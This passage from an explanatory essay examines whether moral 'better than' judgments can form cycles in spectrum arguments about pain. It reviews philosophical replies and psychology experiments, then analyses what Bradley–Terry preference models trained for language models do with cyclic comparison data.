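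The incommensurability also has to persist however long the milder pain lasts. Otherwise we could lengthen the pains until each was worse than the one before, and the cycle would return. *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* (Handfield and Rabinowicz, 2018) examines this reply alongside the appeal to vagueness. Pummer finds persistent incommensurability only slightly more plausible than the claim that the milder pain is better however long it lasts.

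### Almost better

Parfit suggested that in spectrums of populations, incommensurability might occur at every step. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, think this goes too far, because it would mean that taking one second of pleasure from each excellent life while adding millions of such lives was not an improvement. It also fails to explain why people's mistakes all go in the same direction. People confidently judge each step in a spectrum to be an improvement, or in the case of pain, a change for the worse, whereas they feel pulled both ways or neither way when they ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius.

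They solve this by treating incommensurability as a matter of degree. On their view, one option is better than another if people ought to prefer it, meaning that every permissible ranking places it higher. Options are incommensurable if permissible rankings disagree, and if nearly all of those rankings favour one option, that option is *almost better*. Einstein and Bach may be incommensurable as geniuses, but Einstein is easier to compare with Chopin or Schumann, and he was simply a greater genius than Salieri.

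Applied to pain, the permissible rankings could be the same 25 that illustrated vagueness, each with its threshold in a different place. Every outcome is then almost better than the next, because it is higher in 24 of the 25 rankings, or 96%. Z is higher than A in all of them, so it is better. With $n$ outcomes, the share for neighbours is

$$\frac{n-2}{n-1},$$

so the more steps there are, the closer each comes to being a genuine change for the worse. People who judge that A is better than B are mistaken, but only because they confuse "almost better" with "better".

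On this account, "better" cannot form a cycle because every permissible ranking is transitive, but "almost better" can. Each outcome from A to Y is almost better than the next, and Y is almost better than A because it is higher in 24 of the 25 rankings. This is a Condorcet cycle, with permissible rankings in place of voters.

The partial ranking of the 26 outcomes is the same as before, except that incommensurability replaces indeterminacy. If all 25 rankings are permissible, Z and A are the only pair in which one outcome is better than the other. If the permissible thresholds all lie between J and P, then K to O are incommensurable with every other outcome, and the rest keep their order.

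Hájek and Rabinowicz show that any complete and transitive ranking that puts the last outcome in the right place must have a threshold, so on their account every permissible ranking of this kind gives unlimited weight to some slight difference in intensity. Someone who finds that unreasonable in a theory of value may find it just as unreasonable in a person's preferences. Hájek and Rabinowicz would reply that people may reasonably disagree about where pain becomes unbearable, even if they all have to set the threshold somewhere.

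They accept that vagueness could solve the puzzle similarly, but the two accounts can have different implications for choice. If every ranking is permissible, a person can pick the outcome that is best in any one of them without making a mistake. On some theories of vagueness, however, there is an exact threshold that nobody can discover. She would then be choosing under uncertainty, as Handfield notes, and might have reason to avoid an outcome that could turn out to be the worst. P is best if the threshold lies just before it, and is better than every outcome from A to J wherever the threshold lies. K is best if the threshold lies just before it, but is worse than every outcome from A to J if the threshold comes later.

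## Whether people's moral judgments really cycle

Philosophers on all sides of this dispute assume that people make the judgments in a spectrum argument and stand by them. Temkin's evidence is two questions he asked each audience once. One set of circular answers can come from an error or a change of mind, so psychologists ask the same questions many times and count how often people give each answer.

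Repeated answers can also seem to form a cycle when a person has a consistent ranking each day. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always lets her choose between two places. Out of 30 choices for each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her rankings on those three days follow the same pattern as those of Condorcet's three voters. A person's moral priorities could vary from day to day in a similar way.

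Indifference causes another problem, because most experiments make people choose even when they have no preference. Someone who tossed a coin for each of three comparisons would give circular answers a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Repeating the questions doesn't solve this, because each pair would probably still have a small majority one way or the other, and these chance majorities would form a cycle about as often. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that with small samples it is easy to mistake such majorities for real preferences.

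### Three models of a person's choices

To separate these possibilities, researchers compare people's choices with explicit models. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, define three that researchers have also applied to people:

- In the *weak utility model*, a person has one ranking and follows it at least half the time in every comparison. Her other answers are errors.
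- In the *high certainty model*, she has one ranking and follows it at least 90% of the time in every comparison.
- In the *general random utility model*, she can have different rankings at different times, and each answer follows the ranking she has at that moment. Her choices reflect a mixture of rankings.

Jim's adviser fits only the mixture model. That model still excludes many patterns, because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If a person chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, her ranking must include both preferences at least 80% of the time. She must therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, her choices must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

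$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1.$$

Suppose she chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 40% of the time. No single ranking fits, because she usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. But her choices satisfy the triangle inequality, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is between 0 and 1. She would choose this way if she ranked the options ABC 40% of the time and BCA, CAB, and CBA 20% of the time each.

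With three options, a mixture of rankings can explain any choices that satisfy the inequality however we label the options. The same is true with four or five, provided that every set of three satisfies it, but larger sets must meet further conditions. The models give different verdicts on these four patterns:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | Mixture of rankings |
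|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | fits | fits | fits |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | does not fit | does not fit | fits |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | fits | does not fit | does not fit |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |

The last row is a settled cycle. The triangle inequality also implies that the rates for A over B, B over C, and C over A cannot add up to more than 2, so a mixture of rankings can produce a majority cycle only if those rates average two-thirds or less. The rates for Jim's adviser average exactly two-thirds.

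### Cycles in choices between gambles

Much of the research on cycles uses gambles, because researchers can design them so that people are likely to make cyclic choices. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that this happens when people ignore small differences on one dimension and decide on another. Suppose gamble A offers a 40% chance of $10, B a 37% chance of $11, and C a 34% chance of $12. Someone who ignores differences in probability of less than five percentage points prefers B to A and C to B, because the prizes are larger. But she prefers A to C, because the six-point difference is too large to ignore. Handfield's invented word "ertnog" has the same structure, with height in place of probability and mass in place of the prize.

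Tversky gave eight students every pair from a set of five gambles 20 times, with other questions in between so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. He counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time, and concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this method would also have found a cycle in the choices of Jim's adviser.

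Tversky's statistics were also faulty. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected them in 1985, only one of his violations remained statistically significant. A later reanalysis by Myung and colleagues supported Tversky but did not consider mixtures of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the mixture model on 107 sets of choices from other studies, each pooled across many people. Only four departed from it significantly, no more than would be expected by chance.

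Some individuals may still choose in cycles. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* reports a study in which 30 people each made 200 choices between gambles, and 18 of them were classified as intransitive on a numerical index. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed the choices in a commentary on the paper. They found that transitive models best explained 14 people's choices and models permitting cycles best explained seven people's, but there was too little evidence to classify the other nine. For four of the seven, the best model was one in which people ignore small differences, as Tversky had proposed.

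Choices that pass these tests can still include cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018) gave 100 people sets of three gambles that worked like Temkin's dice, so always choosing the likelier winner would produce a cycle. Some results appeared to violate both the weak utility model and the triangle inequality. Birnbaum (2020) argues in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* that neither test properly compares transitive and intransitive models when people's preferences can vary.

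Averaging a person's choices for each pair can hide circular judgments. Suppose that on 40% of occasions a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and on the other 60% she ranks C above B above A. Overall, she chooses C over B 60% of the time, B over A 60% of the time, and C over A every time. These rates fit both the weak utility model and the mixture model, even though her judgments are circular 40% of the time. Birnbaum favours an alternative model in which a person keeps one set of true preferences throughout each block of questions and makes random errors. Researchers can then look for circular patterns that recur within a block.

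Voorhoeve argues in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"* that Tversky's mechanism, together with findings on how people evaluate painful episodes, also explains the pain spectrum. On this account, neighbouring pains are so similar in intensity that people decide by duration, but nobody can overlook the difference in intensity between torture and a hangnail. If the judgments come from a mental shortcut, there is less reason to trust them.

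However, people can make the neighbouring judgments without a shortcut. Someone who carefully multiplies intensity by duration will also conclude that a slightly milder pain lasting twice as long is worse. Voorhoeve's explanation would be more convincing if people abandoned these judgments when someone drew their attention to the drop in intensity.

### Moral comparisons and trade-offs

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter and other colleagues applied the three kinds of model to moral choices. They asked 28 people to compare violations of different moral principles in pairs. Each person's choices were consistent with a single ranking followed at least half the time, and also with a mixture of rankings. A model that allowed only a few errors fitted poorly. The mixture model performed best in a statistical comparison.

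These people's moral priorities seem to have been uncertain, but their choices can be explained without a cycle. Most of the participants also agreed that physical harm was the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad, according to Wasson and colleagues, who used the same kind of comparison to test language models.

Birnbaum's objection applies to this study too, since choices can fit both models and still include some cycles. Wasson and colleagues also cite the study as an example of research that pools answers from different items or conditions. Pooling can hide cycles. If a person judged one set of cases in a cycle and another set in the reverse cycle, her average for every pair would be 50%, which fits a mixture of rankings perfectly. There is also no particular reason to expect cycles when people compare cruelty with disloyalty, whereas spectrum arguments involve trade-offs between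 the seriousness of a harm and its duration or the number of people who suffer it.

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) did test trade-offs between numbers of deaths. They asked 1,745 people what would be the morally right way for a country to end a war it was certain to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and so save soldiers on both sides. Each of 21 scenarios offered two to seven combinations of civilian and military deaths, and people chose one. They answered all the scenarios twice, with different information about whether the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

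The researchers compared the answers with a standard from economics, the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*. It forbids choices that together imply that one option is both better and worse than another. For example, suppose that in one scenario a person would spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, when she could have saved 7 million soldiers and no civilians. In another scenario, she would save 6 million soldiers and no civilians, when she could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 4 million soldiers. If saving more lives is always better, her choices imply this cycle:

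| Outcome | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Why it is better than the next outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 3 million | She chose it in the first scenario |
| 2 | none | 7 million | It saves more soldiers |
| 3 | none | 6 million | She chose it in the second scenario |
| 4 | 1 million | 4 million | It saves more soldiers than outcome 1 |

Such inconsistencies were rare. Between 71% and 78% of people had none, depending on the information about civilians and soldiers, while simulated people who chose at random had a median of 61 inconsistencies. Some participants were automatically consistent because they always chose the same extreme, such as sparing every civilian. Among those who sometimes compromised, between 58% and 64% still had no inconsistencies.

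This is good evidence that people can weigh two moral goods consistently. But every scenario traded lives for lives, and the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed varied only from about 1.2 to 7. Nobody had to compare a death with millions of headaches, where people might judge by a different consideration.

### How many small harms outweigh a large one

Experiments on *partial aggregation*, the view that numbers count only when the harms are close in seriousness, come closer to a spectrum. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff tested whether ordinary people agree with this view. They described four medical conditions to 77 people: appendicitis, which is fatal without treatment; a brain growth that causes constant headaches; a damaged knee; and a cyst on the hand that hurts about once a month.

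Participants then compared the conditions in all six possible pairs. In each case, a hospital could open an operating room for ten patients per quarter with the more serious condition or for a larger number with the less serious one. People could say how many patients would be enough for the doctor in charge to choose the second option, or say that no number would be. The table shows the percentage who said that no number would be enough:

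| More serious condition | Brain growth | Knee damage | Cyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Brain growth | | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | | | 86% |

Overall, 58% of participants gave a number for some pairs but not others, as partial aggregation implies, while 39% never gave a number and 3% always did. The comparison of appendicitis with the cyst strongly supports the end-to-end judgment in spectrum arguments, but the neighbouring comparisons do not support the steps, because most people refused to trade even between adjacent conditions.

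The figures also limit how many people could have made cyclic judgments. For a cycle through all four conditions, a person would have to give a number for each neighbouring pair, be willing to make the same trade-offs for larger groups, and give no number for appendicitis against the cyst. Only 14% gave a number for knee damage against the cyst, so at most 14% could have done all three. For a cycle without the cyst, the limit is 32%, the share who gave a number for appendicitis against the brain growth. The percentages don't show how many people's judgments actually formed either cycle.

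The low limits don't show that people would reject the steps in a longer spectrum. Here only three steps separate a fatal illness from an occasional ache, so each step is much larger than those in the pain spectrum. Some participants may have said "no number" because it was easier than working one out. Participants were also asked what the doctor should do, not which outcome would be better. Kneer and Viehoff chose this wording because an option could provide greater benefits and still be wrong to choose.

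In the earlier studies that Kneer and Viehoff review, between about a third and just over half of people held that moderate harms could not outweigh severe ones. Some of those studies used small or unrepresentative samples, such as economics students or philosophers. Their own sample was also small and consisted of online workers in the United States.

Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004), in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, asked master's students to compare five health states, one of them fatal, by stating exactly how many people treated in one state would be equivalent to a given number treated in another. If treating one person in state A is equivalent to treating ten in state B, and treating one in B is equivalent to treating ten in state C, then treating one in A should be equivalent to treating 100 in C. None of the 39 students in the analysis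 gave answers that met even a minimal version of this requirement. They did no better when the states were close in severity.

These ratios do not multiply correctly, but a person can make such errors and still rank the states themselves consistently. Inconsistent ratios can, however, imply a cycle once the numbers of patients vary. Suppose a student gives the first two ratios above but says directly that one person in state A is equivalent to 200 in state C. If her ratios apply to groups of any size, then treating 11 people in state B is better than treating one in state A, treating 120 in state C is better than treating 11 in state B, and treating one in state A is better than treating 120 in state C.

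However, these answers may not be settled judgments. It is hard to name an exact ratio between two illnesses, and a student who guessed would almost never give three ratios that were consistent with each other.

### Options that are neither better nor worse

Some experiments report violations of transitivity that are not cycles. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) asked 99 people to compare a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as an artist. Thirty-three said that neither career was better, and gave the same answer when the legal career came with two extra holidays. Twenty of the 33 (60.6%) then said that the legal career was better with the holidays than without them, which was not significantly more than chance. In a second experiment, which compared going out with friends with playing sport, the figure was 70.8%, significantly more than chance.

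These answers have the same pattern as the small-improvement argument for incommensurability. They contain only one judgment that something is better, so they can't form a cycle of "better than". As Messerli and Reuter acknowledge, they instead violate the principle that if A is not better than B and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C. Anyone who thinks the two careers are incommensurable can give all three answers and still accept that "better than" is transitive. The choices were also about what people wanted for themselves, and the percentages cover only those who twice said that neither option was better.

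A second experiment by Kneer and Viehoff has a similar structure but concerns a moral choice. A cobra has bitten two women, and Sally has one dose of antidote and can reach only one of them. One woman's husband has a mild headache, and Sally also has an aspirin. Kneer and Viehoff report that the judgment against letting such a minor benefit decide whom to save was as robust as the judgments in their first experiment.

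Someone who thinks Sally should toss a coin may still agree that saving a woman and curing the headache is better than saving the same woman without curing it. These judgments again form no cycle. The person may also favor the coin toss because it gives both women a fair chance, and not because of a view about which outcome is better.

### Answers that depend on the question

People can also reverse a moral judgment depending on whether they judge two actions separately or side by side. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 people. The studies asked about killing a person directly to save many others and killing a person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse than the indirect one when they judged the two separately, but as less bad when they judged them side by side.

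Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found a similar effect with cancer treatments. One treatment kept more patients alive, and the other relieved a painful symptom. Some people either chose which treatment was more ethical to fund or rated both. Others filled in a missing survival rate that would make the two equally ethical, a method called *matching*.

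Suppose someone says that the treatment that relieves the symptom would need to save 88% of patients to be as good as the other. If it only saves 80%, this answer implies that the other treatment is better. People favoured the treatment with the higher survival rate in 85% of comparisons in matching tasks like this one, but in only 60% when choosing or rating. The same reversal appeared when students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart.

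An extra option can also change a choice. Suppose one gamble offers a 40% chance of $25 and another a 30% chance of $33. Adding a third gamble, a 40% chance of $22, makes people more likely to choose the first, even though the third is clearly worse than the first. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, found almost the same pattern when people chose between plans for rescuing victims of a natural disaster. This fits the view that a comparison can depend on which other outcomes are available, but the extra option is irrelevant to the merits of the other two, so the change looks more like a mistake than a response to a reason.

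None of these reversals is a cycle, because each involves only two options. But researchers could create a false cycle by combining answers to different kinds of question. Someone might judge A better than B and B better than C when choosing, and C better than A when matching, even if either method alone would have given a consistent ranking.

### Testing a whole spectrum

No published experiment appears to have repeatedly asked the same people to compare every neighbouring pair in a spectrum as well as its two ends, so it is unknown how many people would consistently give answers that form a cycle. Existing studies can't show that such people are rare, because most used comparisons in which no spectrum argument predicts a cycle. Temkin's audiences accepted the steps as a general rule, and Kneer and Viehoff asked about each pair only once.

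A long spectrum would also be hard to test. Every ranking must contradict at least one comparison in a cycle. In a cycle of 26 comparisons, someone who switches between rankings can therefore agree with each comparison up to 25 times out of 26, or about 96% of the time. So a person who gave each of the 26 answers about pain 95% of the time could still have a consistent ranking at every moment. Her answers would look much like this if she always believed in a threshold for awful pain but placed it somewhere different each time.

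Rachels's migraine example would make a more practical test because its nine outcomes require only nine comparisons, eight between neighbours and one between the two ends. A mixture of rankings can match the cyclic answers to these comparisons at most 89% of the time on average. Repeating each comparison 20 times would take 180 questions, fewer than the 200 that Tversky's students answered about their five gambles.

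Researchers could also compare the five-minute migraine with each of the six outcomes not yet paired with it, bringing the total to 300 questions. If a person's threshold varied, she should become less likely to favour the short migraine as the alternatives became milder. If she had a settled cycle, her answer should change abruptly at one outcome, even though she consistently judged that outcome worse than the one just before it.

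## What a single score does to cyclic judgments

Training a Bradley–Terry model produces scores whether or not the comparisons fit a ranking. A developer who trained one on judgments about the pain spectrum would get a ranking of all 26 outcomes, even if every judge's judgments formed a cycle. The ranking would depend on how often the judges answered each question as well as on their answers.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar work out what the scores represent when none fit exactly. For each pair, they measure the gap between the share of people who chose the first option and the share the model predicts. Their measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average extra penalty a model incurs for predicting the wrong share. Training minimises the average divergence across pairs, with each pair weighted by its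 share of the questions. If some scores reproduce every share exactly, every divergence is zero and the weights make no difference. Otherwise the model must be wrong about some pairs, and a given error adds less to the average if annotators seldom compare that pair.

### The cycle test

Differences between scores cancel around a loop, so scores can fit the data only if the log-odds around every loop of comparisons add up to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that this condition is also sufficient if the comparisons connect all the options and no pair gets a unanimous answer. If one option has a score of 0, the score of any other option is the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the first option. Every such chain gives the same total, because any two of them form a loop, around which the log-odds add up to zero.

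For three options, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) give an equivalent condition in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*: the two possible circles of answers must be equally probable. Condorcet's three voters don't meet this condition, because if we independently pick one of them at random for each question, the three answers form the majority circle with probability 8/27 and the opposite circle with probability 1/27.

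Data can fail the test without containing a majority cycle. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but the log-odds around the loop are 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1. A failed test therefore shows only that the percentages don't fit one set of scores, not that anyone made cyclic judgments.

If annotators have compared every pair, checking every set of three options for inconsistency is enough. If they haven't, a longer loop can be inconsistent even when every set of three is consistent. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a loop of six options. The same problem arises in the pain spectrum when judges compare only the neighbouring outcomes and the two ends. They then never compare all three pairs within any set of three outcomes,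 so a developer looking for inconsistent triples would have no complete triples to check.

### Separating what a ranking can represent

When the test fails, scores can still represent part of the data. Jiang and colleagues split the comparisons into a rankable part and a cyclic component. The rankable part consists of the score differences that best fit the data by weighted least squares, and the cyclic component is the remainder. The cyclic component favours no option overall, because each option's weighted log-odds in it add up to zero.

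For a single loop whose pairs all have equal weight, the cyclic component is the average log-odds around the loop. In the example with three majorities of 73%, the log-odds around the loop are 1, 1 and −1, so the average is 1/3. Subtracting 1/3 from each leaves 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3, which add up to zero and correspond to scores of 4/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 0 for C.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic component to check whether a ranking is meaningful. They don't assume that this component consists of errors, since cycles can also arise when a group's members have different preferences, as in a Condorcet cycle, or when one person judges by several criteria. They also suggest looking at where the inconsistency lies. Diners' preferences might be cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all diners prefer the second group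 to the first. A ranking of such data is reliable for distant options but not for close ones. The pain spectrum doesn't fit this pattern, because people are confident about both the close comparisons and the most distant one.

Xing proves that when all the log-odds are small, Bradley–Terry training returns approximately the scores of the rankable part, so the cyclic part has almost no effect on them. This happens because probabilities near 50% change almost in proportion to the log-odds, which makes the training penalty nearly the same as a squared error.

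A symmetric three-way cycle has no rankable part, so the model gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. This is true however large the log-odds are because, as Hamilton and colleagues explain, the fitted scores for a given set of questions depend only on how many comparisons each option wins. If we reverse one answer favoring A over B, one favoring B over C, and one favoring C over A, each option loses one win and gains another, so the scores stay the same. A group that unanimously judged A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A would produce the same scores as a group that unanimously judged the opposite, or one that answered at random.

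### Fitting the pain spectrum

The pain spectrum is less symmetric, because people may be surer of one judgment than of another. Suppose 73% of judges prefer each outcome to the next (log-odds of 1) and 88% prefer Z to A (log-odds of 2). The developer asks only about these 26 pairs, each equally often.

The log-odds around the loop add up to 27, an average of about 1.04 per comparison. Subtracting the average leaves a rankable part of −0.04 for each neighbouring comparison and 0.96 for Z over A. The neighbouring comparisons change direction because judges were less sure of them than of the average comparison in the loop.

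These log-odds are too large for the approximation to be accurate, but the exact fit is easy to find. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each outcome equals the actual number. Around a loop of equally frequent questions, this means that the model underestimates every judgment in the circle by the same number of percentage points. Let $d$ be the difference in score between each outcome and the next, so that Z scores $25d$ below A. If $\sigma(x)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability for a score difference of $x$, then

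$$\sigma(1) - \sigma(d) = \sigma(2) - \sigma(-25d).$$

The solution is $d \approx -0.024$. The model predicts that 49.4% of judges prefer each outcome to the next and that 64.4% prefer Z to A. Both predictions are 23.7 points too low. The model ranks Z best and A worst, and reverses all 25 neighbouring judgments.

The model scores Z above A because Z wins more comparisons. If judges answer each question 100 times, A wins 73 comparisons against B but only 12 against Z, for a total of 85 out of 200. Z wins 27 against Y and 88 against A, for a total of 115. Each outcome from B to Y wins 73 against the next outcome and 27 against the one before, for a total of 100. Because these outcomes each win half their comparisons, the model spaces them evenly between A and Z, so each outcome from A to Y scores slightly below the next.

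Now suppose the developer asks about A and Z only one fifth as often. The condition becomes

$$\sigma(1) - \sigma(d) = \tfrac{1}{5}\left[\sigma(2) - \sigma(-25d)\right],$$

and $d$ is about 0.22. The model now predicts that 55.6% prefer each outcome to the next, the same direction as the judges' answers. But 25 differences of 0.22 add up to 5.6, so it also predicts that 99.6% prefer A to Z, when only 12% of the judges did.

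| How often judges compare A with Z | Each outcome over the next | A over Z | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual answers | 73% | 12% | none |
| As often as each neighbouring pair | 49.4% | 35.6% | Z best, A worst |
| 61% as often | 50% | 50% | all equal |
| One fifth as often | 55.6% | 99.6% | A best, Z worst |

The judges hold the same views in every row, but reducing the end-to-end question from one in 26 questions to one in 126 reverses the ranking.

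Norcross defends the ranking from A to Z, but he does so by arguing that people misjudge the end-to-end comparison, whereas the developer gets that ranking by asking about the comparison less often. The ranking from Z to A is harder to defend, since it rejects every trade-off between a slightly milder pain and a much longer one. A philosopher who believes in a threshold can keep the end-to-end judgment and reject only one step, but the model cannot return such a ranking from these data. The answers are the same at all 25 steps, so the fit makes the score difference the same at each step and spreads the error over all of them.

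Higher agreement among the judges doesn't make the result more stable. If 95% of judges gave each of the 26 answers, roughly the level Temkin estimates, every outcome would have the same score as long as the developer asked all the questions equally often. If the developer asked the end-to-end question half as often as the others, the model would predict that about 90% of people prefer A to Z, although 95% prefer Z.

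Further training can turn small differences in score into large differences in probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for a language model fully trained to produce high-scoring answers. The formula multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the answer's score and a larger $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point. In the first fit, Z scores only 0.59 above A. If the model was originally equally likely to recommend either, and $\beta$ is 10, it becomes about 370 times as likely to recommend Z as A. In the second fit, the same model becomes about 270 times as likely to recommend A as Z, even when $\beta$ is 1.

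### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

No ranking can agree with every judgment in a cycle, so a model that reverses some of them might seem to be doing what any ranking must do. Xing gives an example in which a ranking could agree with every majority, but the fitted one does not. Three options have true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log-odds are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C, and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, so most people choose the better option in every pair. If annotators compare each pair equally often and $\varepsilon$ is small, the fitted scores are about

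$$s_A = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon, \qquad s_B = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon, \qquad s_C = 0,$$

which puts B above A.

The same reversal occurs when $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. Then 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. With 100 answers on each pair, A wins about 120 comparisons and B about 128, because B's large majority over C more than makes up for its loss to A. The model predicts that 53% of people prefer B to A.

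Xing attributes the uneven majorities to differences in attention. In his model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in value multiplied by how much attention people pay to that difference, plus any bias towards one option, such as a preference for a familiar format. A and C differ in value by 2, but the difference is hard to notice, so only 60% of people choose correctly. A split near 50% can therefore mean two answers are about equally good, or one has a serious fault that few annotators notice. A standard preference model treats both cases as a small difference in value.

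More answers of the same kind would not help to tell them apart. Xing proves that if biases can take any form, every assignment of values to the options is compatible with the observed percentages. Without biases, the values must at least agree with the majority on each pair. Uneven attention alone therefore can't explain a majority cycle, although it can explain a cyclic component. To explain the judgments about pain as mistakes, we would need something that makes most people choose the worse outcome in at least one pair. Voorhoeve suggests that they ignore small differences in intensity, which could have this effect.

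### The Borda count

Xing's example follows a known pattern in voting theory. The *Borda count* ranks options by their average win rate against the others. In the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so B comes first even though A beats every other option. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks options by Borda count when annotators compare every pair equally often, data is unlimited, and the model can give each option any score.

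Halpern and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, the model's average predicted success for each option equals the option's actual average. Every option faces the same set of rivals, so a higher score always means a higher predicted average. An option with a higher actual average must therefore have a higher score. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* points out that in a sports league where every team plays every other team equally often, the model likewise orders the teams by their win-loss records.

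An average of this kind measures how many people prefer an option but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that asks users of a college-admissions assistant whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the topic gets a low score, even though poorer users lose far more without it than the others gain. In the pain spectrum, an 88% preference for Z over A means that judges agree more about that comparison than about the others, not that they think the difference in value is larger.

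The 26 questions about pain don't meet the conditions for the Borda result, because they leave out 299 of the 325 possible pairs. Every outcome from B to Y wins half of its comparisons, but the model gives these outcomes different scores because their opponents have different scores.

If judges were asked about all 325 pairs equally often, the developer would no longer choose which questions to ask. The ranking would then depend on judgments that are not part of a spectrum argument. Suppose first that 73% of judges prefer the earlier outcome in every pair except A and Z, where 88% prefer Z. The Borda ranking is then B, A, C, D and so on to X, Z, Y. A and Z each move by only one place, and torture still ranks far above a hangnail, because one pair among 325 has little effect.

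Suppose instead that 73% prefer the earlier outcome when the two are at most twelve steps apart, and 88% prefer the later, milder one when they are further apart. The ranking then runs from Z to A. It contradicts the majority in all 234 of the 325 pairs where most people preferred the earlier outcome, because the majorities in the other 91 pairs are larger. Few people have considered pairs that are a moderate number of steps apart, so it is hard to say which of these patterns, if either, real judges would show.

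### Duplicates and single answers

Even when annotators compare every pair equally often, the ranking depends on which options the developer includes. Suppose two thirds of people make each of the three judgments in the rescue example, which gives the three rescues equal scores. Now add a fourth rescue that saves ten million and one fingers, and assume people treat it like the rescue that saves ten million and split evenly between the two. Saving the life now ranks first, but only because the option it beats appears twice. It wins 56% of its comparisons on average, compared with 50% for each finger rescue and 44% for saving the arms.

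Near-duplicates are common in the data for language models because the models often express the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours. With suitable weights, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores. But someone has to decide how to measure closeness, and that decision determines whether ten million fingers and ten thousand arms count as two kinds of rescue or variants of one.

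The Borda result also assumes that the model learns from percentages, but developers often collect one answer per pair or replace several answers with the majority's choice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that if the data contain exactly one such answer for every pair, the model ranks options by how many others they beat (the *Copeland rule* in voting theory). An option that beats all the others then always comes first, which the Borda count doesn't guarantee.

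Xiao and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why preference models work well in practice, though they add that companies collect single answers mainly to save money. A single answer is weak evidence of what most people think. If 60% of people prefer A to B, an annotator chosen at random will prefer B 40% of the time.

Majority labels do not resolve a cycle. In the loop of 26 questions, each outcome beats one neighbour and loses to the other, so all the scores are equal. If all 325 pairs are labelled and the preference reverses for outcomes more than twelve steps apart, each outcome from A to M beats 12 others and each from N to Z beats 13. The model would then rank all the milder pains above all the more intense ones and score the pains within each group equally. It would reproduce the end-to-end judgment but give both outcomes the same score in 24 of the 25 steps.

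These results apply to a model that can score each option independently. A real preference model calculates all its scores from the same learned parameters, so changing one score usually changes others. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that models whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features can put one answer below another that every annotator considers worse. The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, but these models can, because the comparisons that most influence the fit may shift the shared weights against it.

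### The information lost

If a developer keeps the original percentages, the cyclic component also gives an estimate of how much information a single score discards. Xing shows that when the log-odds are small,

$$\text{average loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{8} \times \text{average squared cyclic component},$$

where the loss is the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence that any scores can achieve, and both averages give each pair its share of the questions as its weight. The fraction comes from the fact that, near 50%, two predictions whose log-odds differ by $x$ have a divergence of about $x^2/8$.

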